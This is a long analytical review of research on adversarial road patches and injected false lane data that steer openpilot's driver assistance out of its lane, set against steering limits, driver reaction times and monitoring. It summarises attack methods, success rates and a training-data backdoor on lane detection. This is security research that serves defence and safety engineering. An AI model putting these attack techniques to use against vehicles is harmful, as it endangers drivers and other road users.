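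Sato and colleagues ran the founding study. Their patch looks like dirty asphalt to a driver but bends the lane lines that openpilot detects. They tested it in three ways, with different limits between the deception and the road:

| Experiment | Where the deception enters | What limits the steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | patch drawn into the images | 0.25° per 10 ms, in a model of the car | car reached the lane line in at least 97.5% |
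| Driving simulator | patch on the simulated road | 0.25° per 10 ms | car hit a barrier or truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry on a dead-end road | false lane data, injected in software | the car's real interface and EPS | car hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 trials |

### Recorded drives and simulated roads

The recordings come from a human-driven 2017 RAV4 traveling between San Jose and San Francisco. Sato and colleagues picked 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads, and tested an attack to the left and one to the right on each. Because a recording doesn't respond to steering, they calculated after each frame where the wrong command would have put the car, then shifted and rotated the next image to match.

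The attack used patches at three levels of visibility. With the faintest patches, the car reached the lane line in 78 of 80 scenarios, after 0.903 seconds on average. At each of the two more visible levels, it reached the line in all 80, after about 0.89 seconds.

In the simulator, openpilot 0.6.6 drove at 65 mph beside a concrete barrier and at 45 mph towards an oncoming truck. The car hit the barrier after 0.97 seconds and the truck after 1.36 seconds. Without the patch, the car strayed less than 2 cm from its path. The outcome was the same in runs that started with the car almost touching a lane line, because openpilot first steered back towards the centre and then followed the patch.

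Neither test includes the panda or an EPS. Both apply the angle limit of 0.25° per control step. Sato and colleagues cite Tinkla, a project for modifying Teslas, for this limit, but the simulated car has the dimensions of a Toyota RAV4. The experiments therefore test one plausible steering limit, which may not match that of any car openpilot drove at the time.

### Why one deceived frame is not enough

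Under this limit, one deceived frame turns the steering wheel by at most 1.25° and moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 mm at 45 mph. The 0.3 mm figure is high because it assumes the wheel is at 1.25° for the whole frame. If the wheel turns gradually to that angle, the car moves about 0.1 mm.

If the next frame is correct, the wheel turns back at the same rate, and the car is left with a sideways speed of about 1 cm/s. openpilot routinely corrects larger errors.

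A patch therefore has to deceive the network repeatedly while the car turns. Sato and colleagues calculated how each wrong command would move the camera, then adjusted their patch's pattern to suit the whole sequence of views. They compared this with two simpler attacks. One used a pattern optimised for many possible views within a single frame. The other was a straight white line, for which they tried every position in the patch area and kept the best.

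| Length of the patch area | Full method | Single-frame method | White line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

The steering limit is very effective against the simpler attacks when the patch is short. It keeps a single deceived frame from doing serious damage, and the single-frame pattern never succeeded at 12 m with the limit in place. But the limit only raises the skill and the length of road an attacker needs, and the full method still worked in two thirds of cases at 12 m.

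A patch can be this short because the limit also slows the car's recovery. In a simple geometric model of the RAV4 at 65 mph, without tyre slip, the car is only 6 cm off its path after 0.36 seconds of deception, which is about seven frames and little more than 10 m of road. But the steering wheel has turned by 9°, and turning it back takes another 0.36 seconds, during which the car keeps gaining sideways speed. Even if openpilot detects the true lane again and steers back as fast as the limit allows, the car still just reaches the highway lane line.

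A limit that lets steering fall faster than it rises avoids some of this. openpilot's torque limits for Toyotas work that way.

The car stayed in its lane longer when the attack pattern had gaps. When Sato and colleagues put the pattern on 8 of the 15 sections of the patch area, the attack still worked in 94% of scenarios, but the average time to reach the lane line rose from 0.89 to 1.28 seconds. With 6 sections, it worked in 76% of scenarios and took an average of 1.63 seconds. These averages exclude failed attacks, so the typical delay was probably somewhat longer.

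### Measured times and calculated times

A step of 0.25° every 10 milliseconds is 25° per second. For the RAV4 at 65 mph, that rate produces a lateral jerk of about 4.7 m/s³ with tyre slip included, which is close to the limit in UN Regulation 79.

If the wheel turns at this rate from the start, the car's deviation can be calculated from the jerk alone. The table compares the calculated times with the measured ones. It includes three scenarios from *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), an early report on the same kind of patch, assuming that the same car and limit apply.

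| Test | Speed | Sideways distance | Measured time | Calculated, no tyre slip | Calculated, with tyre slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early report, recorded drive | 78 mph | 0.745 m | 0.9 s | 0.72 s | 0.92 s |
| Early report, recorded drive | 65 mph | 0.745 m | 1.0 s | 0.82 s | 0.98 s |
| Early report, simulator | 45 mph | 0.745 m | 1.3 s | 1.05 s | 1.16 s |
| Barrier, simulator | 65 mph | 0.76 m | 0.97 s | 0.82 s | 0.99 s |
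| Truck, simulator | 45 mph | 0.55 m | 1.36 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |

The calculation without slip suits the recorded drives because the model that moved the car in the main study ignores slip. The simulator models the tyres, so the last column is the better comparison for simulator results.

On the highway, the attacks came within about 0.2 seconds of the fastest drift the limit permits. The 80 recorded scenarios averaged 0.89 seconds, which is also close to the limit. The fastest permitted drift would average roughly 0.8 seconds if the highway clips were at about 65 mph and the local ones at about 45 mph.

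Sato and colleagues printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and placed openpilot's real camera in front of them. With the patch, openpilot requested about 24° of steering to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without it. The request stayed between 20° and 25° under 12 levels of lighting. At the limit of 25° per second, the wheel needs almost a second to reach 24°, and by then the car is at the lane line. The wheel therefore lags behind the planner's request for the whole drift, which suggests that the steering limit, more than the patch, determines how long the driver has to react.

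The truck scenario fits the calculation less well. The car took about 0.3 seconds longer than calculated with slip, so the attack used less than half of the permitted jerk. The false path may have curved more gently, or timing may have started before the car began to steer.

In the early report, the time to leave the lane also fell as speed rose, from 1.3 seconds at 45 mph to 0.9 seconds at 78 mph. Three rounded values are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a fixed limit on how fast the steering angle can change, which allows more jerk at higher speeds.

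Sato and colleagues describe no cap on the steering angle itself. The simulated car's lateral acceleration would have been about 4.6 m/s² when it reached the highway line, roughly 50% above the UN ceiling of 3 m/s². Enforcing that ceiling would have delayed the crossing by only about 0.02 seconds, though it would have reduced how far the car went afterwards.

### The Camry trials

For the real-car test, Sato and colleagues installed openpilot in a 2019 Camry and drove at 28 mph, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage. They replaced the output of the lane-detection network with a sequence of false outputs recorded in the simulator at the same speed, rather than putting a patch on the road. Everything after the network was real, including the controller, the interface to the car, the power steering and the tyres.

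Cardboard boxes stood just outside the lane. The Camry hit them in all 10 trials with the attack and in none of the 10 trials without it. It hit them with its front in five trials and with its side in the other five.

These trials are the best evidence that the steering limits in a real car allow it to follow a false lane. They are weaker evidence of how quickly the attack moves the car, because Sato and colleagues report collisions rather than the car's path or the time it took. They also don't show whether a driver could have recovered the car, since the aim was to let the attack run.

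openpilot steers this Camry by torque, so the angle limit from the simulations doesn't describe it. Under comma.ai's older torque rule, which probably applied at the time, the jerk is about 1.6 m/s³ if this car responds like slightly newer Camrys. It would then drift 0.285 m in 1.0 second.

At 28 mph, the simulated angle limit permits almost the same jerk as the Camry's torque limit, about 1.5 m/s³, so the false outputs from the simulator suited the real car well. At 65 mph, the angle limit permits three to five times as much jerk as the torque limit. The Camry trials therefore support the simulated drift at low speed, but they can't confirm that a real Toyota would leave a highway lane in 0.97 seconds. With the torque limits, it would more likely take 1.2 to 1.4 seconds.

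The car's other safety features offered little protection. Lane departure warning did not trigger because it used the same false lane data. Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota tuned the braking to act only when a collision is almost certain. That is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it leaves the driver to correct a slow sideways drift.

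A driver could in principle avoid the attack by noticing the patch and taking over before the car reaches it. Sato, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* by showing 100 people driver's-view images of a local road and asking at each image whether they would take over. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over one second before the car left its lane, just before the patch took effect. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about as many as for a plain patch.

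Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was biased. It excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the normal road, so the remaining participants were probably more trusting than average. Still, asphalt patches are common, and most drivers will have no reason to act until the car moves off course.

### What happened when the limit was halved

The patch experiments used one steering limit throughout. *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) compares two. The attack altered openpilot's steering commands directly instead of creating a false lane, but the car responds to a wrong command in the same way. openpilot 0.8.9 drove at up to 60 mph in the CARLA simulator. The attack changed the steering by either 0.5° or 0.25° per step of about 10 milliseconds, with 240 runs for each combination of direction and step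 size.

| | 0.5° per step | 0.25° per step |
|---|---|---|
| Steering left: runs with a hazard | 77.9% | 37.5% |
| Steering left: runs with an accident | 72.9% | 0.4% |
| Steering left: average time to the hazard | 1.11 s | 1.33 s |
| Steering right: runs with a hazard | 100% | 100% |
| Steering right: runs with an accident | 100% | 100% |
| Steering right: average time to the hazard | 1.63 s | 1.39 s |

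For these attacks, a hazard means that the car left its lane, and an accident means that it hit something.

The smaller step almost eliminated accidents in attacks to the left, although the car still left its lane in more than a third of runs. It prevented nothing in attacks to the right. The car had started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail, on a road that curved to the left, so it had little space to cross and the curve made it easier to drift right.

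The smaller step should delay the hazard in both directions, but the hazard to the right came 0.24 seconds earlier. Some other difference between the runs must also have affected the timing, so the size of the improvement on the left is uncertain too.

A simulated driver who acted 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem prevented none of these steering hazards. In the 0.25° runs, this was partly because the simulated driver reacted only to alerts and to commands outside the permitted range, so it had almost nothing to notice when the attack stayed within the limits. A real driver might see the car drifting. In the 0.5° runs, the simulated driver did have something to notice but still acted too late.

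The smaller step also removed most warnings. With 0.5° steps to the left, openpilot raised an alert in 51% of runs, compared with 0.4% for 0.25° steps. An older fault-injection study on openpilot, *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), found alerts before the hazard in 914 of 1,316 cases. Those alerts were mainly about saturated steering and came, on average, more than 1.8 seconds before the hazard. Crude faults trigger alerts because they reach the steering limit. An attack that stays just below the limit makes the car drift more slowly but avoids these alerts, which can benefit the attacker if the driver relies on them.

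Because CARLA doesn't run the panda, Zhou and colleagues kept the 0.25° attack within the limits they found in comma.ai's code and documents, and assumed the real panda would have accepted the same commands.

### Adding a safety check and a driver

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the panda's contribution. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a software copy of the panda's logic and a simulated driver. The car drove at 50 mph and approached a slower vehicle in six traffic scenarios.

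They also did without a patch, and instead changed the network's desired curvature by 3% while the car was crossing the place where a patch would lie, which they equate with up to 10° at the steering wheel. The simulated driver steered back to the lane centre 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning, or after the car came within 0.5 m of a lane line. Without any protection, every curvature attack ended in an accident, which here includes driving out of the lane.

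| Protection | Accidents prevented, curvature attack | Accidents prevented, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and safety check | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, safety check and independent emergency braking | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Independent emergency braking alone | 40.8% | 41.7% |

(The mixed attack also falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead. "Independent" braking uses its own sensor, which the attack doesn't affect.)

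The check made no measurable difference to the curvature attack. Each row has 120 runs, so 48.3% and 45.8% are 58 and 55 runs, and chance could easily explain a difference of three.

This doesn't show that the panda's limits are useless. Chen and colleagues' table has no row for the check alone, so its own effect is unknown. They state thresholds for speeding up (2 m/s²) and braking (−3.5 m/s²) but none for steering, so it isn't clear that the copied check restricted the steering at all.

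Even a check with the UN limits might have blocked nothing. In a car like the RAV4, 10° of steering at 50 mph produces about 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration by simple geometry, well below the 3 m/s² ceiling. openpilot's own software also adjusts its commands to fit the panda's limits. If the simulation included that adjustment, the limits slowed the drift in every row of the table, including those without the check.

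In the mixed attack, adding the check to the driver reduced prevention from 69.2% to 38.3%, a difference of 37 runs, which is far too large for chance. Chen and colleagues explain that emergency braking can make things worse because it has priority over the driver and may interrupt a steering correction. They don't explain the drop with the check, which has the lowest priority and shouldn't interfere with the driver. The problem seems to be with steering, since the driver's steering took 3.16 seconds on average to take effect with the check and 0.93 seconds without it. The check may have blocked some of the driver's corrections by mistake. Until someone repeats the experiment, the mixed-attack results are weak evidence about the real panda, which isn't located between the driver and the steering wheel.

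#### How much the driver's speed mattered

Chen and colleagues also varied the driver's reaction time, with no other protection active:

| Reaction time | Accidents prevented, curvature attack |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% |

The decline isn't steady, but the small rises at 2.0 and 3.0 seconds are probably noise. The large drop between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds is more convincing and agrees with the calculated crossing times, which are near or slightly above 1 second for most limits.

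A simulated driver who needed 3.5 seconds to react still prevented 40% of accidents, which is surprising because a car at the UN limits would be several lanes away by then. The vehicle ahead may explain much of this. Emergency braking alone prevented about 41% of the accidents, because the car came too close to the vehicle ahead and stopped before leaving the lane. At the 2.5-second setting, the simulated driver braked for a similar reason in 30% of runs. On an empty road, nothing would have triggered either kind of braking, so slow drivers would probably do much worse.

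The rule for when the driver notices is also generous. Without any attack, openpilot came within 0.5 m of a lane line in four of the six scenarios. In some runs, the driver's 2.5-second reaction time may therefore have started before the attack did.

Slippery roads reduced the benefit further. The driver, the check and emergency braking that relied on the deceived camera together prevented 44 to 47% of curvature accidents as road grip fell to half its normal value. At a quarter of normal grip, roughly an icy road, they prevented 18%. Steering limits that assume dry asphalt don't help when the tyres have too little grip for the driver's correction.

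### openpilot without lane lines

Sato and colleagues attacked versions of openpilot that steered partly by detected lane lines. In 2022 comma.ai made "laneless" driving the default. Since then, the network has used the video as a whole to predict where a human would drive, and openpilot has not steered by lane-line positions.

This removes only part of what the old patches exploited, because version 0.7.0 already followed a blend of the lane lines and a predicted path. An attacker could in principle design a new patch against the predicted path alone.

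It is unknown whether that would work as well. Even among the older, lane-based versions, a patch made for one network succeeded against another only 63% of the time on average, so an old patch probably wouldn't transfer reliably to a current version. Chen and colleagues tested a laneless version, openpilot 0.9.7, but they wrote the false curvature directly into its output and based the size of the error on the older patch experiments. They therefore showed how this version responds to a false curvature, but assumed that a patch could produce one.

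The most recent closed-loop test of openpilot used ordinary visual disturbances instead of an attack. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drove it at up to 45 mph through eight simulated scenes with features such as shadows, reflections, tyre marks and road damage. They counted a failure when the car deviated by more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds. This happened in 92% of frames in the road-damage scenes, and tyre marks led the car into a wall.

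Zhang and colleagues don't state which version of openpilot they used, so the result can't show whether laneless driving helped. They ran the test in CARLA, again without the panda. Their criterion is also very easy to meet. A steady lateral acceleration of 0.09 m/s², less than the sideways pull of a normally sloped road, moves a car 0.285 m in 2.5 seconds. Almost any steering limit that still lets a car follow bends would permit that deviation.

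Other systems that plan directly from camera images give mixed evidence. In *Off the Rails* (2026), physical patches led several such systems to plan frontal collisions, but the off-road rate stayed at 0% in every condition. If that held generally, steering limits would matter less for these systems and braking would matter more. But in *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches did control direction. A small physical test vehicle, set to drive straight ahead, steered left, straight or right depending on the patch shown on a phone screen, and it completed the full sequence in both test environments. So a planner that does not rely on lane lines can still be misdirected. Neither experiment involved openpilot or the steering limits of a production car.

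Results from images alone should be interpreted more cautiously. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a 57% success rate on 100 photographs from closed roads, with traffic cones as the trigger. The attack requires tampering with the network's training data, and the experiment measured detected lanes without a car following them. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that fooled a detector more than 70% of the time had no effect on the complete driving system. Steering limits are one reason this can happen, because they let a false lane that appears in scattered frames move the car only slightly.

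Factory lane centering is harder to study because its software is closed. In 2019, researchers at Tencent made a Tesla follow a false lane of white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. Sato and colleagues consider it unclear whether their patch would work on Tesla's or GM's systems, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests on production vehicles to future work.

openpilot's steering limits have changed along with its network. Under the stricter limit for the 2023–24 RAV4, a car with a fully deceived planner would need about 1.3 seconds to reach the highway lane line at 75 mph, compared with roughly 0.9 seconds under the old limit of 25° per second. The times from the original study are therefore probably a few tenths of a second too short for this car.

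## Whether drivers can correct the car in time

At the strongest steering that the UN rules allow, a car reaches a highway lane line about one second after it starts to turn. Under openpilot's limits on a Camry, it takes about 1.2 seconds. Whether that is enough time depends on how soon the driver steers back. Attack researchers usually assume that drivers take 2.5 seconds to react, but experiments with real drivers have found reaction times as short as 0.4 seconds and cases where the driver did not react at all.

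### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Sato and colleagues used a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds, taken from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers. According to the handbook, an average driver takes 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard after seeing it and another 0.75 to 1 second to act, a total of 2.5 to 2.75 seconds. British guidance and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose the lowest value so as not to exaggerate the attack's success.

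All of these figures are for braking, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary driving, people steer all the time but brake only when something happens. With lane centering on, they steer only occasionally too, so Sato and colleagues expect, by analogy, that steering will take about as long as braking.

The analogy is reasonable for a driver whose hands are in their lap. It is weaker for a driver holding the wheel, because they feel the wrong command as a pull on their hands and can resist it without first seeing and identifying a hazard.

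Drivers also react slightly sooner by steering than by braking. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 simulator study, summarises a German government review of 160 sources on reaction times. Drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to brake after a surprising event, and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds less to steer. For an urgent and unexpected event, the study gives an expected steering reaction time of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. But these values come from people driving manually.

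The main reason to think 2.5 seconds is too short is that supervising drivers lose attention. The UK government's evidence review *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* reports that drivers have lower attention and situational awareness when using combined steering and speed assistance than when driving manually. UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, warns that drivers may become less and less involved, even though they must still intervene immediately when the system reaches its limits. Sato and colleagues make the same argument and call their figure conservative.

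The assumed driver reaction time hardly affects the attacks' success rates. The attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, so most would still count as successful if drivers were assumed to react in 1.5 seconds. The assumption has a much larger effect on how far the car goes past the line before the driver corrects it.

### The experiment in which 40% of drivers crashed

Sato and colleagues support the claim that real drivers are slower than 2.5 seconds by citing a study of Tesla Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after the system failed. That study is the 2019 experiment by Loeb and colleagues, and Sato and colleagues describe it slightly inaccurately.

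*How Age and Gender Affect Emergency Takeover in Self-Driving Cars*, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia researchers' own account of their study, describes a driving simulator, not a Tesla. The 60 participants were teenagers, adults and people over 65, and they learned to switch on an autopilot much as they would in a Tesla. At one point the simulated car unexpectedly drove towards a closed highway exit, and the driver had 6.2 seconds to brake. Forty percent crashed, and 21% did not react. Everyone who reacted in less than 4 seconds avoided the crash.

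So about half of the crashes probably involved drivers who never reacted, and the others involved drivers who took at least 4 seconds. That is good evidence that a supervising driver can be completely inattentive, but it doesn't show well how fast people respond to a wheel that turns by itself, because the drivers in these crashes had to notice that the car was heading for the wrong place and then brake.

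Half of the oldest group crashed, and a few of them had fallen asleep. Drivers with an extra mental task did better than those without one. The researchers concluded from the videos that the task had kept them awake.

Loeb, Vo-Phamhi and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*, report a more urgent situation, in which the automation asked drivers on a curving two-way road to take over 2.2 seconds before a collision. Only 12% had their hands on the wheel. All drivers who reacted within 0.65 seconds avoided the crash, and all who reacted after 0.9 seconds crashed. The group has the same size, sex ratio and age mix as the one from 2019, so these may be the same people.

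Drivers who reacted after 1 second had 1.2 seconds left, which was not enough to move the car out of danger. They had also been warned, whereas a misdirection attack normally comes without a warning.

### Drivers faced with unexpected steering

Few experiments have made the car itself go off course while someone supervised it. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* (Witt, Raisch and colleagues) did so on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) used a simulator, as did the 2023 forensic study. *Standardization-Project Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), from the German car industry association VDA, covers people driving manually on a test track in cars with steer-by-wire, in which a motor turns the front wheels on electronic command.

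| Setting | Drivers analysed | Speed | What went wrong | Hands | Response | Where the car went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway in Arizona | 18 | 65–70 mph | drift towards the hard shoulder, strength not given | off | 0.42–1.44 s | several cars put one wheel over the line |
| Simulator, country-road bend | 31 | up to 62 mph | too little steering for the bend | off in 29 cases | about 0.8 s after reaching the centre line | all crossed into the oncoming lane |
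| Simulator, slow bends | 19 | 18 mph | constant steering error, up to about 0.8 m/s² | loosely on | about 1.1 s for the strongest error, 5.8 s for the weakest | off the road in 0.25% of trials |
| Test track, straight | 24 and 28, in two cars | 50 mph | front wheels steered left and right by themselves for 2.1 s | both on | no reaction time given | one driver touched a cone |

On the highway, a trained safety driver in the passenger seat triggered the drift. Of the 20 participants, 8 used driver assistance regularly and 12 had never used it. Each experienced one drift with an urgent warning and then one without. Reaction times, measured from the first sideways movement to the driver's steering input, were significantly shorter with the warning.

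All the drivers regained control, but the safety driver had to stabilise the car in some cases, partly because some participants steered back very strongly. The result suggests that 2.5 seconds is too long a reaction time to assume for an attentive driver, even with hands off the wheel. Witt and colleagues, who all work for BMW, triggered drifts only when the driver was paying attention and the space beside the car was empty. They say that a follow-up study found even faster reactions when the car was close to another object.

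The result doesn't show that drivers can handle the strongest drift the rules allow. With the UN limits and a correction of 3 m/s², a driver who steers back after 0.42 seconds ends up only 9 cm off centre, but one who takes 1.44 seconds ends up 3.9 m off, more than a whole lane. With openpilot's limits on the Camry, the slower driver still ends up 2.0 m off. In the experiment, the cars that left their lane had only one wheel over the line, so the drift was probably much gentler than Regulation 79 permits.

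In the slow bends, the error resembled a misdirection attack fairly closely. The simulated car began to turn slightly too much or too little without any alert, which Mole and colleagues compare to a system that starts following the wrong marking. The drivers held the wheel loosely and took over by pressing a paddle behind it.

The weaker the error, the longer they waited. If T is the time the car would need to leave the road with no correction, the fitted average reaction time is

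reaction time ≈ 0.64 T − 0.33 seconds

Steering limits give drivers less extra time to correct the car than they might seem to, because drivers react later when the car drifts more slowly. If a limit makes the car take one second longer to leave the road, the driver reacts 0.64 seconds later, which leaves only 0.36 seconds of added safety margin. By simple geometry, the car had moved about 0.3 m sideways when the average driver took over after the strongest error, and about 0.5 m after the weakest. The slower drift was still easier to stop, because the car was moving sideways at about 0.2 m/s instead of 0.65 m/s.

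The formula can't hold for the much faster drifts in attack experiments. For a car that leaves the road after 1 second, it would give a reaction time of 0.31 seconds, which is implausibly short. The errors in the experiment were also weak, at 0.8 m/s², about a quarter of the UN ceiling. A tighter limit may therefore add more time than the formula suggests when the car swerves violently, and less when the drift is already gentle.

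Drivers left the road in only 9 of roughly 3,600 trials, but each driver did 192 trials with an error in every one, so they knew what was coming. Mole and colleagues cite research in which unprepared drivers took about a second longer to respond. With that extra second, their model predicts that more than 75% of drivers would leave their lane if the automation stopped steering in a 500 m bend at 60 mph or a 2,000 m bend at 70 mph. The model treats the car as a single point, so the tyres would cross the line earlier than it predicts.

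In the model, differences between one driver's own trials also account for more of the variation (61%) than differences between drivers (35%). A driver who recovers well in one trial may not do so in the next, so it is hard to solve the problem by selecting or training good drivers.

**In the country-road bend**, the system limited lateral acceleration to 3 m/s², which is too little for a 190 m radius above about 86 km/h (53 mph), so the car ran wide into the oncoming lane. An attack that makes the system steer too little in a curve would have a similar effect.

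The drivers had good reason to react quickly, because an oncoming car was 2.75 seconds from collision when their car crossed the centre line. They were aged 24 to 46 and had no distracting task. Even so, all 31 who had the system on crossed the line, and their cars spent an average of 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane.

The drivers needed 0.37 seconds to start moving their hands, 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and begin steering, and 0.65 seconds more to reach the full steering angle. The timing started when the car reached the centre line, because the drivers reported seeing no need to act until then or just before. They therefore made almost no use of the time the car spent drifting within its own lane. When a system steers too little, drivers also feel no sudden pull on the wheel.

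The forensic study cites an earlier simulator experiment with a sudden crosswind on a straight road, which is closer to an attack that steers the car out of its lane. Drivers took 1.27 seconds on average to steer with steering and speed assistance on, and 0.69 seconds when driving manually. At the UN limits, the car would already have crossed the highway lane line by the time the assisted driver steered, but not by the time the manual driver did.

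On the test track, the motor steered the front wheels alternately left and right in a lane 2.75 m wide. One driver touched a cone in the first car, and none did in the second. This test is mild compared with a false lane, which can steer the car in the same direction throughout. On the track, the wheels changed direction about every 0.35 seconds, so the car had no time to drift far.

In another VDA test, the steering wheel's torque suddenly rose by 2.2 N·m during a slalom at 60 km/h and stayed there for 10 seconds. This increase is somewhat less than the 3 N·m that openpilot may request on GM cars. Ninety-five percent of the drivers noticed it, and most of those who noticed steered against it or corrected their course. One driver left the marked lane. So drivers with a hand on the wheel usually feel a torque of this size, at least when they are already steering actively.

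### What "controllable" means to a safety engineer

*Controllability of Active Steering System Hazards* (2006) treats controllability, one of the factors in an ASIL rating, as a measurable question of how large a deviation between the desired and actual wheel position a driver can control, and for how long.

VDA gives the classes in ISO 26262 as follows:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C0 | controllable in general, merely distracting |
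| C1 | more than 99% of average drivers can usually control it |
| C2 | more than 85% can usually control it |
| C3 | the average driver usually can't, or only barely |

In practice, experts often choose the class, and the test-track study tested their judgement. For twelve combinations of fault and vehicle, engineers from several car makers and suppliers set the fault to a strength they considered C0. Ordinary drivers then experienced the faults without warning. A combination passed if at least 20 drivers gave valid data and none of them left the marked lane.

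Of the twelve combinations, nine passed, two failed because one driver in each left the lane, and one had too few valid runs. The experts were mostly right, but they had classed the faults in the two failed combinations as merely distracting. VDA points out that those drivers may have started closer to the cones than the others, but people don't always drive in the middle of real lanes either.

A test with 20 drivers also provides limited evidence. If 15% of all drivers could not control a fault, a random group of 20 would all succeed only about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰), so a test with no failures is decent evidence for C2. If 5% could not control it, all 20 would still succeed 36% of the time. To support the 99% in C1 equally well, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 drivers with no failures.

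The larger problem is that people on a test site are unusually attentive, even, VDA warns, when given a cover story about the purpose of the study. Its tests went no higher than 80 km/h, and it cautions against applying the results directly to faster driving. A steering limit that passes such a test has been shown to work only for alert drivers at moderate speed.

Suppose a limit allows 99.5% of attentive drivers to recover, but only half of those looking at a phone. If drivers look at their phones a tenth of the time, 94.6% recover overall, and the limit's rating falls from C1 to C2. These numbers are invented, but the experiments suggest that short delays can have large effects. In the 2021 takeover study, only a quarter of a second separated the reaction times that always avoided the crash from those that never did.

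An attack makes this worse because every car that passes with lane centering on is exposed to the patch on the road. A component fault affects one car at a more or less random moment, and engineers can partly rely on its being rare. At a recovery rate of 94.6%, about one deceived car in 18 would fail to recover, and the attacker wouldn't need to know which drivers were looking away.

### Hands-free driving and driver monitoring

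In the forensic study, drivers took 0.44 seconds on average to move their hands to the wheel. If a driver whose hands are already on the wheel steers back after 0.7 seconds, then at the UN limits the car ends up about 0.5 m off centre, still inside the highway lane line. If the same driver first has to reach for the wheel and steers back after 1.14 seconds, the car ends up about 2.2 m off centre, well into the next lane.

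Many drivers let go of the wheel even when the system requires them to hold it. In the forensic study, the simulated system followed the 15-second rule in Regulation 79, yet 29 of 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees when the car ran wide after almost 9 km of faultless automated driving. Officially permitting hands-free driving would have changed little for these drivers.

Hands-free systems usually monitor the driver with a camera. This can keep drivers more attentive, but an alert comes too late for someone who looks away just before the car reaches a patch. In the BMW used in Arizona, the first alert came after the driver had looked away for 3 to 5 seconds. An urgent request to take over followed 4 seconds later, and after another 4 seconds the car began to stop itself. An attack at the UN limits would take the car out of its lane before the first alert.

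Monitoring can still reduce the harm, because it makes long glances rarer and detects drivers who have fallen asleep, as some did in the 2019 experiment. It is less suited to detecting a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. Mole and colleagues had drivers listen for certain letters while supervising the car. The task left their eyes free to watch the road, but it delayed their reactions by about 0.2 seconds and made their first steering correction about 12% smaller for the same urgency.

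*Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), from IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, states that good monitoring should ensure that drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it, with escalating alerts if they do not.

The tests check whether the monitoring can be fooled. Testers cover the camera, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face and strap a weight to the steering wheel. In one test the driver faces forward but looks down at the centre of the wheel, which shows whether the system tracks the eyes or only the head. A car that passes can detect when its driver isn't watching. The tests don't include a sudden steering error, so a good rating isn't direct evidence of whether a watching driver could correct one.

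IIHS also wants lane centering to share the steering with the driver instead of switching off whenever the driver adjusts the wheel. IIHS reasons that a system that switches off discourages drivers from steering along with it. Shared steering should help against an attack too, because a driver used to steering along is more likely to have a hand on the wheel when the car begins to drift.

Drivers' beliefs about the system may matter less than their attention. After the drives in Arizona, some participants said the system was responsible for the driving, but they had still grabbed the wheel quickly when the car drifted.

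### Faults, limitations and attacks on real roads

A car using lane centering sometimes leaves its lane even when nothing is broken and nobody has tampered with the road. Before their simulator experiment, the forensic study's researchers drove cars with VW Travel Assist and Tesla Autopilot on a winding country road. In tight bends, a car could cross into the oncoming lane because the system had reached its lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s². The warning to take over appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line.

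In the best-known fatal case, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 and hit a highway barrier. US investigators attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone. An attentive driver might well have corrected the car, and tests with alert participants can't capture this effect of distraction.

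In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with supervised "Full Self-Driving" software. Some reports described cars entering opposing lanes, in some cases with little opportunity for the driver to intervene. That software does far more than lane centering, so these reports are only indirect evidence about simpler systems. Opening an investigation also doesn't establish a defect.

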